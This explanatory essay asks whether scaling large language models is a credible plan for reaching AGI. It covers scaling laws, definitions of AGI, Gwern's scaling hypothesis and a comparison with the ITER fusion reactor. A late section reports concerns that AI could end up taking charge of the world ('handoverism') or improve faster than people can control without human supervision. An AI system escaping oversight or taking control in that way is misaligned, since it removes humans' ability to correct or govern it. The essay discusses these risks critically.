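# Is scaling large language models a credible plan for reaching AGI?

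## What is being scaled, and what reaching AGI would mean

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI that matches capable humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Since about 2020, many researchers and several very rich companies have believed that getting from LLMs to AGI mostly requires scale, meaning larger models, more data and above all more computation. Critics reply that this is a hope until someone explains how scaling would produce AGI. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because "scaling" covers several ways of using computation and partly because people mean quite different things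 by "AGI".

### How developers make and run an LLM

The first and broadest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the task with the words "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", which might plausibly be followed by "blue", "green" or "clear", but not "refrigerator". At every position in an enormous body of text, an LLM gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute those probabilities, so that the token that actually came next would have had a slightly higher probability.

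Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet work well as an assistant. Pretraining is often the stage that uses the most computation, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which also cites a projection that by 2027 the computation for pretraining alone will cost more than $1 billion for some models.

Developers then fine-tune the base model with examples of good answers or with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, many times. A checker or a human rater scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning can also use a great deal of computation, and it does not need new human text the way pretraining does.

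After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The model takes in a user's question and produces one token, the software appends it to the text, and the model runs again to produce the next one. Every token requires computation, called inference compute, and a developer can choose to use much more of it by having the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that this had become common practice among developers by early 2026. The model runs inside a harness, the software that manages its tools, memory and attempts at a task. When the weights are fixed, anything a model appears to remember from last week must come from notes that the harness kept and fed back in.

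In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that "effective compute", which accounts for both added computation and better algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year. The computation that a dollar buys has risen about 1.5 times a year, and spending on hardware about 2.5 times. Together these roughly account for the fourfold yearly growth in the computation used for the largest training runs, which compounds to about a millionfold over a decade. Algorithms have also improved, so that reaching a fixed level of performance takes about a third as much computation as the year before. Multiplying the three factors (1.5 × 2.5 × 3) gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to ten, with a warning that every factor is uncertain.

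Some of what people call scaling has been research into more efficient algorithms, so progress can't be credited to scale alone. Companies can buy more chips, but researchers had to find the efficiency gains, mostly through many small changes that added up.

### Loss and perplexity

Developers judge pretraining by a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Alex Lascarides, in lecture slides for the University of Edinburgh, gives the usual definition: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word. If the model gave the words that actually occurred the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

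loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Suppose the model gave the right next word a probability of 1/8. The loss on that word is ln 8, about 2.08, and the perplexity is 8: the model was as unsure as someone choosing blindly among eight equally likely words. Over three words with probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, the separate losses are 0.69, 2.08 and 1.39. They average 1.39, and the perplexity of the passage is 4.

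Lower is better on both measures, but neither can reach its theoretical minimum on real text. Several words could reasonably follow "so beautifully", and even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probability among them. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates the loss to a model's size, data and training compute. It can be used to forecast how well a future model will predict text, but not, by itself, whether a model with a perplexity of 4 can plan a journey or run a company. A forecast of AGI therefore also needs to specify which abilities AGI requires and explain how they relate to the loss.

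### What would count as AGI

The term AGI is older than LLMs. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, points to a 1997 definition that refers to industrial and military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. The best-known modern definition, from the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify which humans, how much "most" is, or whether physical work such as plumbing counts.

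OpenAI has not kept to one wording either. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the looser phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, replaces a single threshold for AGI with five levels of performance. An "Emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled human. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. To earn a rating, a system must reach that standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. It does not have to perform physical tasks, and it can demonstrate its abilities without being deployed.

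In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging. They thought Competent best matched many earlier definitions of AGI, but placed the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at Exceptional. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as Competent, but describe that as the level of the median human. This is lower than the median among people who have the relevant skill, so the threshold has dropped slightly even within one company.

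In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results, and give each domain ten points. An AI that scores 100% counts as AGI. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025.

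| Domain | What the tests include | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and altering words, sounds, images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
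| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising and generating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition, rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Stronger models have come out since, so the totals only show where models stood in 2023 and 2025. The profile is more useful than the total because equal weights are only one reasonable choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues concede, and an AI that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia. They deliberately leave out economic value, arguing that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. They also mention a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Google's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) takes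 a similar approach to theirs, proposing a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a survey of experts, skilled forecasters and the public, uses the most demanding of the four definitions. To count as AGI, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

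Competent AGI would probably arrive first. It requires middling skill on most tasks and sets no condition on price or availability, although a system that cannot retain what it learns might not qualify if "learning new skills" is read strictly. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI would probably arrive last, because a single occupation that is hard to automate, or a high running cost, is enough to delay it.

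The other two are hard to rank. An AI might do most paid work using long prompts and a good search tool, yet still fail the memory tests of Hendrycks and colleagues. Another might pass all of those tests but be worse at tax law than an experienced tax lawyer, since the tests measure general abilities, not specialised know-how.

So a yes-or-no answer to "will scaling reach AGI?" means little without a definition of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best LLMs of the day already were AGI, because they could converse and perform tasks across so many subjects. On that view, scaling had already succeeded. By contrast, a survey cited by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) gave median dates of 2047 for one version of human-level AI and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was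 largely drafted by language models and checked by human researchers.

### Three claims that share a name

Even when people agree on a definition of AGI, those who say that scaling will achieve it may mean any of three things. Pure scaling is the claim that the same training recipe, with more compute and data, is enough. Scaling with additions is the claim that more compute is enough when combined with incremental changes such as reinforcement learning, tools and memory. Scaling to automated research is the claim that LLMs need only become good enough at AI research to find whatever else AGI requires.

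The difference between pure scaling and scaling with additions matters when interpreting results. GPT-4 scored 0 points on on-the-spot reasoning, and GPT-5 scored 7. GPT-4 owed its abilities mainly to pretraining. For GPT-5, OpenAI added reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason at length, and let it use inference compute to do so. If those changes produced the gain, it is good evidence for scaling with additions. It also counts against pure scaling, because GPT-4 scored 0 despite being one of the largest pretrained models of its time.

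This inference is not conclusive, because GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4 in other ways, and Hendrycks and colleagues had no comparison model that received the same extra computation through pretraining alone. Believers in pure scaling can still argue that a large enough base model would have reached the same score, but they can no longer cite GPT-5's score as a success for scaling pretraining alone.

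Memory storage, by contrast, stayed at zero. That counts against pure scaling, and it doesn't support scaling with additions until somebody names the addition and shows that it works. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. People can reasonably disagree about whether that would be an incremental change or a new kind of system. But the more broadly "addition" is defined, the weaker the claim for scaling with additions becomes. If any future invention counts, the claim amounts to predicting only that AI research will eventually succeed.

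The lack of lasting memory is least damaging to the plan of scaling LLMs until they can automate research. An LLM without such memory, helped by a harness that keeps its notes, might still run the experiments that lead to a better memory. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* comes close to this position and forecasts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within a few years.

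An automated researcher is an attractive target because it is narrower than AGI and relies heavily on coding and mathematics, where LLMs are strong. But research projects last for weeks, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that feeding a model ever longer notes fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, the automated researcher may need the missing ability to accumulate context over such periods before it can start.

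### Why the answer matters

Companies have announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* interprets as a sustained commitment to scaling compute. If scaling alone is enough to reach AGI, most of that money is well spent, and the scarce inputs are chips and electricity. If much of the progress depends on additions to scaling, a laboratory that underfunds research on memory or learning in order to buy hardware is making a mistake, and a rival with less hardware may overtake it. For safety, the question matters largely because it affects warning time. An AI that speeds up AI research could leave regulators far less time to respond than a steady rise in training budgets would. Some preparation cannot wait for an answer because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, systems that fall short of AGI on every definition may still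 be dangerous in areas such as cybersecurity and biology.

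## What a plan for reaching AGI would have to state

Critics argue that anyone who claims making models bigger will lead to AGI should explain the steps in between. They can make this objection while agreeing that bigger models have so far been better. A company could improve its LLMs every year for decades and still fall short of AGI if AGI requires some ability that those improvements don't provide.

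The demand that a plan state its missing steps is older than LLMs. George Heilmeier, who ran the American defence research agency DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions for anyone proposing a research project. One of them, as listed in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, is what is new in the approach and "why do you think it will be successful?"

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks people who expect AGI soon much the same question. Its author thinks that general intelligence means learning quickly from little data, and that today's systems have only a large stock of fixed skills. The main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the video game StarCraft II about as well as top players after the equivalent of 60,000 years of practice against itself. A human professional who had played 16 hours a day from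 birth to age 35 would have had about 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

One answer is to give the machine 2,500 times more experience. The author replies that this much experience doesn't exist for a lot of human work. Almost nobody records psychotherapy sessions, for instance, and many jobs change faster than such a slow learner could relearn them. Another answer is that researchers will find a way to make learning more efficient. The author objects that someone who assumes away one unsolved problem "might as well hand-wave all the way" and pick any date for AGI.

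The post's best argument is that if AGI depends on still-unknown discoveries, ten years of impressive LLMs are a poor reason to expect it sooner. Recent progress is strong evidence for early AGI only if researchers already have most of the basic knowledge and mainly need more compute. This slightly overstates the case, because recent progress also shows how fast a well-funded field with many researchers can solve problems. Still, that is a much vaguer reason for confidence than the steady improvement of LLMs seems to offer.

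The author also overreaches by putting the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand, and supported this partly by claiming that no LLM had ever produced a correct new idea in any academic field. A year later, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The author is still right to ask for the missing steps, but seems to have much less reason to be confident that nobody will supply them.

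In the comments under *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose own guess was that AGI was about 25 years away, objected that nobody has worked out how much compute AGI would need, so nobody can show that it needs more than physics or money allows. This defeats the claim that scaling to AGI is impossible. It is also a problem for supporters of scaling, because a plan without even a rough estimate of the compute required is missing something important.

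### Forecasts, bets, research programmes and plans

Some of this disagreement comes from judging one kind of commitment by the standards of another. People who answer a survey about AGI make forecasts. They give dates and probabilities, and they can be right without knowing how to build AGI.

Scaling LLMs could be a good bet even if nobody can explain how it would lead to AGI. Suppose AGI would be worth $1 trillion to a company, and a $10 billion training run has a 5% chance of producing it. That chance is worth $50 billion, so the company should pay for the run even though it will almost certainly fail. Investors who fund scaling may be reasoning this way, and it would be unfair to complain that they can't explain how an LLM will acquire a lasting memory. The complaint becomes fair once somebody presents the 5% chance to them as a plan for reaching AGI.

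A plan commits someone to particular steps and gives a reason to believe that those steps lead to the target. It may include research, and it may fail, but outsiders can check partway through whether it is on track. In a research programme, by contrast, people pick a promising method and expect to change it as they learn, and finding out that the method doesn't work counts as a result.

Scaling can be all of these at once, even inside one laboratory, but evidence for one may provide very little support for another. For example, the 5% chance above justifies the spending, but it also means there is a 95% chance that the method doesn't work.

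### Six questions

To judge scaling or any of its rivals as a plan, we can ask six things:

1. What is the target?
2. What will the developers do?
3. Why should that reach the target?
4. What resources will it take?
5. What checkpoints would show progress?
6. What result would show failure, and what happens then?

A laboratory might promise that ten times more pretraining compute will produce AGI at the level of a median skilled adult. That would answer the first two questions and part of the fourth. The laboratory could answer the fifth by predicting that the new model will score at least 3 out of 10 on the memory-storage tests on which GPT-5 scored 0. It could answer the sixth by promising to spend half of the next budget on memory research if the score is still 0. The third question is harder, because the laboratory would still have to explain why more text prediction should produce any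 memory.

Most of the six questions have a counterpart among Heilmeier's, which DARPA still uses. He wanted objectives without jargon, a reason to expect success, a cost, a duration, and "mid-term and final 'exams'". He also asked about the limits of current practice, which belongs under the third question here because a developer who can't list what today's LLMs are unable to do will struggle to explain why more compute would fix those limits. His "Who cares?" matters less for AGI, since almost everyone agrees that it would be important.

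The sixth question is stricter than anything on Heilmeier's list. He asked about risks, but DARPA is separate from the projects it funds and can stop paying when one fails its exams. A company that scales its own models sets and grades its own exams. Unless it commits in advance to some result that would change its mind, it can treat every disappointing model as a reason to build a larger one.

### ITER and its trend line

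Supporters of scaling have a good reply to the third question, which is that a plan can rest on a measured regularity without a theory of why it holds. Engineers also plan this way, sometimes on projects that cost enormous sums, and the ITER fusion reactor is a useful comparison.

Seven partners, including China, Europe and the United States, are building ITER in southern France at a cost of tens of billions of euros. According to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, the aim is to produce about 500 megawatts of fusion power for 400 seconds from 50 megawatts of heating. Physicists call the ratio of fusion power to heating power Q, and here it would be 10.

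Whether ITER gets there depends heavily on its energy confinement time, which is the energy stored in the plasma (the hot, electrically charged gas) divided by the rate at which energy leaks out. Turbulence carries much of the heat away, and turbulence is horribly difficult to calculate. For this reason, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks*, physicists have long relied mainly on empirical power laws. They measure confinement in existing tokamaks, the doughnut-shaped magnetic machines of which ITER will be the largest, and fit a formula to the results. Sonnino, Sonnino and colleagues (2014), in *Determination of the Dynamic ITER Energy Confinement Time Scalings*, give the version that an expert group recommended for ITER's design:

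τ = 0.0562 × I^0.93 × R^1.97 × B^0.15 × n^0.41 × P^−0.69 × ε^0.58 × κ^0.78 × M^0.19

Here τ is the confinement time in seconds, I the current in the plasma, R the machine's major radius, B the magnetic field, n the plasma's density and P the power it loses. The last three terms describe the plasma's shape and the mass of its ions. Each exponent is the measured sensitivity of confinement time to that term. If everything else stays the same, doubling the radius nearly quadruples the confinement time (2^1.97 ≈ 3.9), and doubling the power loss cuts it by more than a third.

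In *Comparison of ITER Performance Predicted by Semi-Empirical and Theory-Based Transport Models*, Mukhovatov, Shimomura and colleagues used ITER's values, including a current of 15 million amperes, a radius of 6.2 metres and a power loss of 87 megawatts, to predict a confinement time of 3.6 seconds, with a standard deviation of 14%. With 40 megawatts of heating, that margin corresponds to a Q between 7 and 13, and their 95% interval is 3.5 to 18. They also scaled up a single experiment from JET, a smaller tokamak, and got a Q of 6 to 13. Models based on turbulence theory gave overlapping results, but these depended on the temperature near the plasma's edge, which nobody could predict well.

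ITER has a numerical target, a formula with error bars, independent checks on the formula, and a timetable. It plans to start research operation in 2034 and to begin using deuterium and tritium, the fuel its main target requires, in 2039 (ITER, 2024). Until then nobody will know whether the extrapolation was right. ITER shows that serious people will build on a trend without a full theory, but it doesn't yet show that such a plan can succeed.

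Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Confinement scaling with machine size* that a newer fit predicts a confinement time of 3.07 seconds, about 15% less than the old one. Mukhovatov and colleagues found that Q rises roughly as the cube of the confinement time, so a 15% shortfall would reduce an expected Q of 10 to about 6.

The estimated benefit of size has shrunk as physicists have added data. In fits by Hall and colleagues, the exponent on the radius fell from 1.7 with the 1998 database to 1.3 with the latest one. They traced the decline to a particular group of experiments. A formula fitted without that group predicts 3.8 seconds for ITER, while one fitted only to that group predicts 1.9. They give an 84% probability that ITER belongs with the more favourable experiments, and they think the pessimistic formula describes past data but is unsuitable for prediction. The three fits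 that showed the declining exponent each accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the data, but this didn't settle which past experiments ITER would resemble.

Trends can also level off. Wang and colleagues describe a small tokamak, ST40, in which confinement improved steeply as the magnetic field rose to 0.8 tesla but hardly improved above that.

### Where the comparison with LLMs breaks

LLM developers, too, have a measured trend and an incomplete theory. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, attributes the practical success of scaling laws to their precision under fixed conditions. Researchers can estimate how the loss will fall as compute grows within one model family, provided the kind of data and the training procedure stay the same. That helps a company decide whether a bigger training run is worth the money, much as the confinement formula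 helped ITER's designers choose the reactor's size.

ITER's trend is in confinement time, the same quantity the reactor needs to reach, and well-understood physics converts that time into fusion power. The comparison with LLMs fails because their scaling laws predict only loss, and no accepted formula converts a lower loss into the ability to hold down a job for a year. Anyone who defends scaling by comparing it to ITER has to supply that conversion, or at least evidence that one exists.

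Benchmarks come closer to the right units, since they measure whether a model can do something, but a score may not measure quite what readers assume. Emadi points out that many studies generate, say, 100 answers to a question and count it as solved if any of them is correct. The user of a real system gets one answer, so the extra attempts help only if the system can pick out a correct one. Emadi declines to infer general intelligence from any benchmark gains.

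ITER's designers also know roughly how far they are extrapolating. To scale up from the JET experiment, Mukhovatov and colleagues had to extrapolate the key quantity, which compares the size of the ions' orbits with the size of the plasma, by a factor of 2.25. Nobody knows whether AGI would take one order of magnitude more compute than today's models or ten, or whether more compute would lead to it at all. LLM developers also keep changing how they build their systems. Once they add reinforcement learning and tools, a curve fitted to pretraining alone no longer describes the resulting system.

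### How much should critics demand?

Requiring a plan to specify every mechanism in advance would rule out far too many plans. It would rule out ITER, because nobody can fully calculate the turbulence in its plasma, and any plan that counted on better algorithms. Nobody could have listed beforehand the many small changes that have made training more efficient each year, yet a planner who expected such changes to continue would have done well.

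Demanding nothing of a plan is no better, because "researchers will find whatever is missing" defends scaling, any rival to scaling, and even a hopeless approach equally well.

A sensible standard would let planners leave a step unexplained if they say which step it is and offer evidence about that step in particular. Falling loss is good evidence that the next model will predict text better, but poor evidence that a model with fixed weights will start remembering last week's conversations. A small model that learned continually, and kept doing so as it grew, would be much better evidence, even if nobody understood why it worked. The standard should also be stricter when the plan costs more. A laboratory can try a $10 million experiment on a hunch, but it should have stronger evidence before spending $100 billion on data centres.

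Critics who say scaling can't reach AGI also need to explain why a particular inability will persist in larger models, preferably in a way that commits them to a prediction. Listing things that LLMs can't do yet isn't enough, because supporters of scaling claim that larger models will do things that smaller ones can't.

### Building AGI and having it go well

A laboratory could answer all six questions and still not know what to do after it built AGI. When people said in late 2026 that the AI companies had no plan, they often meant this.

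Zvi Mowshowitz has repeatedly charged that AI companies have no plan. In November, in *AI #195*, he invited any company with a better plan to tell him about it. In December, in *Being Against Handoverism*, he asked whether the companies' plans amount to letting AIs take charge of the world, which he calls handoverism. He concluded that "The Plan is No Plan", because most of the companies' leaders know that people don't want this and have nothing better to propose. That month he also wrote that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan," in response to companies that denied wanting a handover.

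Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had issued such a denial, which Zvi quotes. Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and said that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. Zvi accepts that Amodei has said this consistently, but wonders what democratic control would mean in practice.

"No plan" is a little harsh, because Amodei had also just set out five things that AI legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had already taken, as Zvi himself notes. In terms of the six questions, Amodei has a target and some actions, but the gap is again at the third question: why should these actions be enough to keep people in charge of systems much more capable than themselves?

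At least one plan attempts a full answer. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander complained that "nobody has a plan for if this AI thing turns out to be real", and presented one by Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. Plan A runs year by year to 2040 and depends on the United States and China agreeing to regulate AI jointly. It is specific about what to do, but it assumes that America makes only good choices, so it explains much less well why anyone would do it. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo intends the plan only as a floor, so that politicians with other proposals have to show that theirs would lead to an outcome at least as good.

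The two complaints about missing plans can come from people with opposite expectations. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that the companies will fail to build AGI. Zvi worries that they may succeed, and wrote in November that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued.

If scaled-up LLMs could take over AI research, that might be the fastest way to find whatever is still missing for AGI. But in the statement that Zvi quotes, Amodei says that this could make AI improve faster than people can control, and that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. A laboratory that takes this warning seriously has to include human supervision in its plan and accept that the plan may take longer.

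## The 2020 scaling hypothesis and GPT-3

The first full statement of the scaling route to AGI came in 2020. In January, researchers at OpenAI published a formula for how a language model's loss falls as training compute grows. In May, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern argued that the formula and GPT-3 together pointed towards AGI.

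### The formula relating loss to compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, with up to 1.5 billion parameters (another name for weights). When they used the best model size for each amount of compute, the loss followed a simple power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant, about 310 million petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second, kept up for a day.

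Using ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a drop of roughly 11%. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute (2^20). Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by the same percentage, but the absolute reduction shrinks. Starting from a loss of 3, the first tenfold increase takes off 0.33, the next 0.29 and the one after that 0.26, and each requires ten times as much additional compute as the one before.

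These returns were poor by most standards but very reliable. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude in compute with no sign of levelling off. Kaplan and colleagues could vary the ratio of the network's width to its depth 40-fold with only a slight effect on the loss. Models trained on one collection of web pages also improved steadily at predicting books and Wikipedia. A company could therefore forecast the result of a much larger training run without inventing anything new.

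GPT-3 was a good test of this. OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute to train it, for which the formula predicts a loss of about 1.76. A curve that OpenAI later fitted to the GPT-3 family gives 1.73.

Kaplan and colleagues warned that the curve had to flatten before the loss reached zero, but their formula predicts a loss as close to zero as you like, given enough compute.

### Chinchilla and the irreducible loss

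The formula came with advice that developers with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times more text. Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported on over 400 models trained at DeepMind and concluded that model size and data should instead grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute.

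Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for shrinking the weight adjustments during training, regardless of the length of the run. This made models trained on less text look worse than they needed to, and contributed to the advice to put most extra compute into model size.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. They estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens, but OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 300 billion.

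So for two years the leading laboratories followed a real trend but used an inefficient training method. The smooth curve did not reveal the inefficiency, because results can also improve smoothly under an inefficient method.

The Chinchilla formula separates the loss into three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to their results. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the added loss from using a finite model, and the third is from training it on a finite amount of text.

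Suppose, for simplicity, that E is 1.7, both penalties are 0.15 and both exponents are 1/3, so the loss is 2.0. Making the model eight times as large and training it on eight times as much text halves each penalty (8^1/3 = 2), and the loss falls to 1.85. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so this takes 64 times as much compute. A sceptic can point out that the loss fell by only 7.5%, while a supporter can answer that half of the avoidable error has gone. Both are correct, and the formula doesn't show which number better indicates what the model can do.

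Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to scale model size and data about equally has held up, but their constants were less reliable. One of their three methods gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent, while another gave 0.462 to 0.534. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed their data, disputed the narrow range and produced revised constants.

Researchers are still improving the formula. In *Skaling* (2026), a revised version cut the error on distant extrapolations about sixfold when the researchers fitted both formulas to a restricted set of runs, but it barely helped when they used the full set. As with ITER's confinement formula, formulas that fit past experiments almost equally well can give different predictions for much larger ones.

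### What GPT-3 could do

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model that used all its parameters on every token. GPT-3 was new mainly in its size. People were surprised that it could attempt a new task when the user described it, or gave a few examples, in the prompt. Developers then usually adjusted a model's weights for each task, but OpenAI did not do this with GPT-3.

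Examples in the prompt could greatly improve GPT-3's accuracy. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, it answered 14.6% of questions correctly with no examples and 29.9% with 64. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it scored 76.2% with no examples. On MMLU, it scored 43.9%, well above the 25% expected from guessing but far below the 89.8% of human experts.

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and rose faster when the models were given examples. GPT-3 beat some systems trained specifically for a task, though not on SuperGLUE or SQuAD2, two well-known tests of language understanding. Brown and colleagues also found that people had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones.

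GPT-2 had shown little of this ability to pick up tasks from examples. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop where participants found it remarkable that scale alone had produced the ability, and several expected much larger models to keep improving.

### Gwern's argument

Gwern began by noting that performance had improved smoothly with scale. He had suspected that further scaling might be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 was nearly twice that size and the gains had not slowed. Training it had cost only about $5 million, so there was plenty of room to scale further.

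Gwern then pointed to GPT-3's new ability to learn tasks from its prompt. Nobody had designed it to do this, and training it to predict a huge variety of text had been enough. He explained this by arguing that good prediction eventually requires understanding. A model first learns simple patterns such as which letters are common, then spelling, then which words tend to appear together. He illustrated this with the loss per character, measured in bits (one bit is about 0.69 of the units used above). Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits, knowing letter frequencies lowers it to about 5, and at around 2 bits the model's sentences start to make sense.

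The errors that remain are rare but revealing. In a sentence where Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things, a model that picks "he" or "she" at random would score less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always gets it right, yet any reader would notice the mistake. Keeping track of who is alive, or where an argument is going, improves the average score by even less. Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and thought that closing the last part of the gap between models and people would take causal reasoning, common sense and an understanding of other minds.

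Gwern argues that a large network trained on enough varied data will learn general rules instead of only memorising examples. In his view, the network contains a great many possible sub-models. Those that memorise do well early in training, but they cannot store every sum on the internet. A sub-model that can add predicts better across varied data and takes up less room, so training eventually favours it.

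From this he reached what he called the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to predict everything. On this view, intelligence is simple units and simple learning rules applied to diverse experience at enormous scale. He contrasted it with DeepMind's approach at the time, which he described as inventing the parts of a mind one by one and then scaling each.

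The strong hypothesis is close to pure scaling, but the essay also allows for additions. Gwern called GPT a big part of AGI, though "not the whole picture", and imagined a later system that combined a much larger multimodal model with reinforcement learning and planning. He has since added a note that this is roughly what happened. If he is right, the outcome supports scaling with additions more than the strong hypothesis.

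The argument that perfect prediction requires intelligence "never struck me as convincing", Gwern wrote, because it doesn't establish how much text or how large a network would be needed, and the required increase might have been absurd. GPT-3 changed his mind because it worked at a price somebody could pay. But he said he didn't know what still larger models would learn, and that as far as he knew nobody else did either.

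Gwern's 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, predicted that lifelong learning would "just happen naturally" in models that kept training as new data arrived. He later noted that research still strongly supports this prediction, but that developers don't yet use lifelong learning in practice. The gap in memory storage will remain until they do.

### How much compute for human-level prediction?

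In a footnote to his original essay, Gwern estimated what it would take to predict text as well as a person. He assumed that GPT-3's loss of 1.73 was twice a human's, which put the human figure at about 0.86. He then took the curve for the GPT-3 family and solved for x, the required multiple of GPT-3's compute:

0.86 = 2.57 × (3,640 × x)^−0.048

Gwern's 2020 extrapolation requires about 2.2 million times GPT-3's training compute, or roughly 7 × 10^29 operations, and the arithmetic is right. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would reach that level about ten and a half years after GPT-3. Gwern estimated the cost at around $10 trillion in 2020 and called the extrapolation irresponsible.

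This compute estimate is fragile. If the human loss were 1.0 instead of 0.86, the same equation would give about 95,000 times GPT-3's compute, less than a twentieth of the original estimate. Gwern had no measurement of human performance on the relevant text and inferred the factor of two from a few other tests. The curve also has no term for irreducible loss, so a loss of 0.86 may not be possible.

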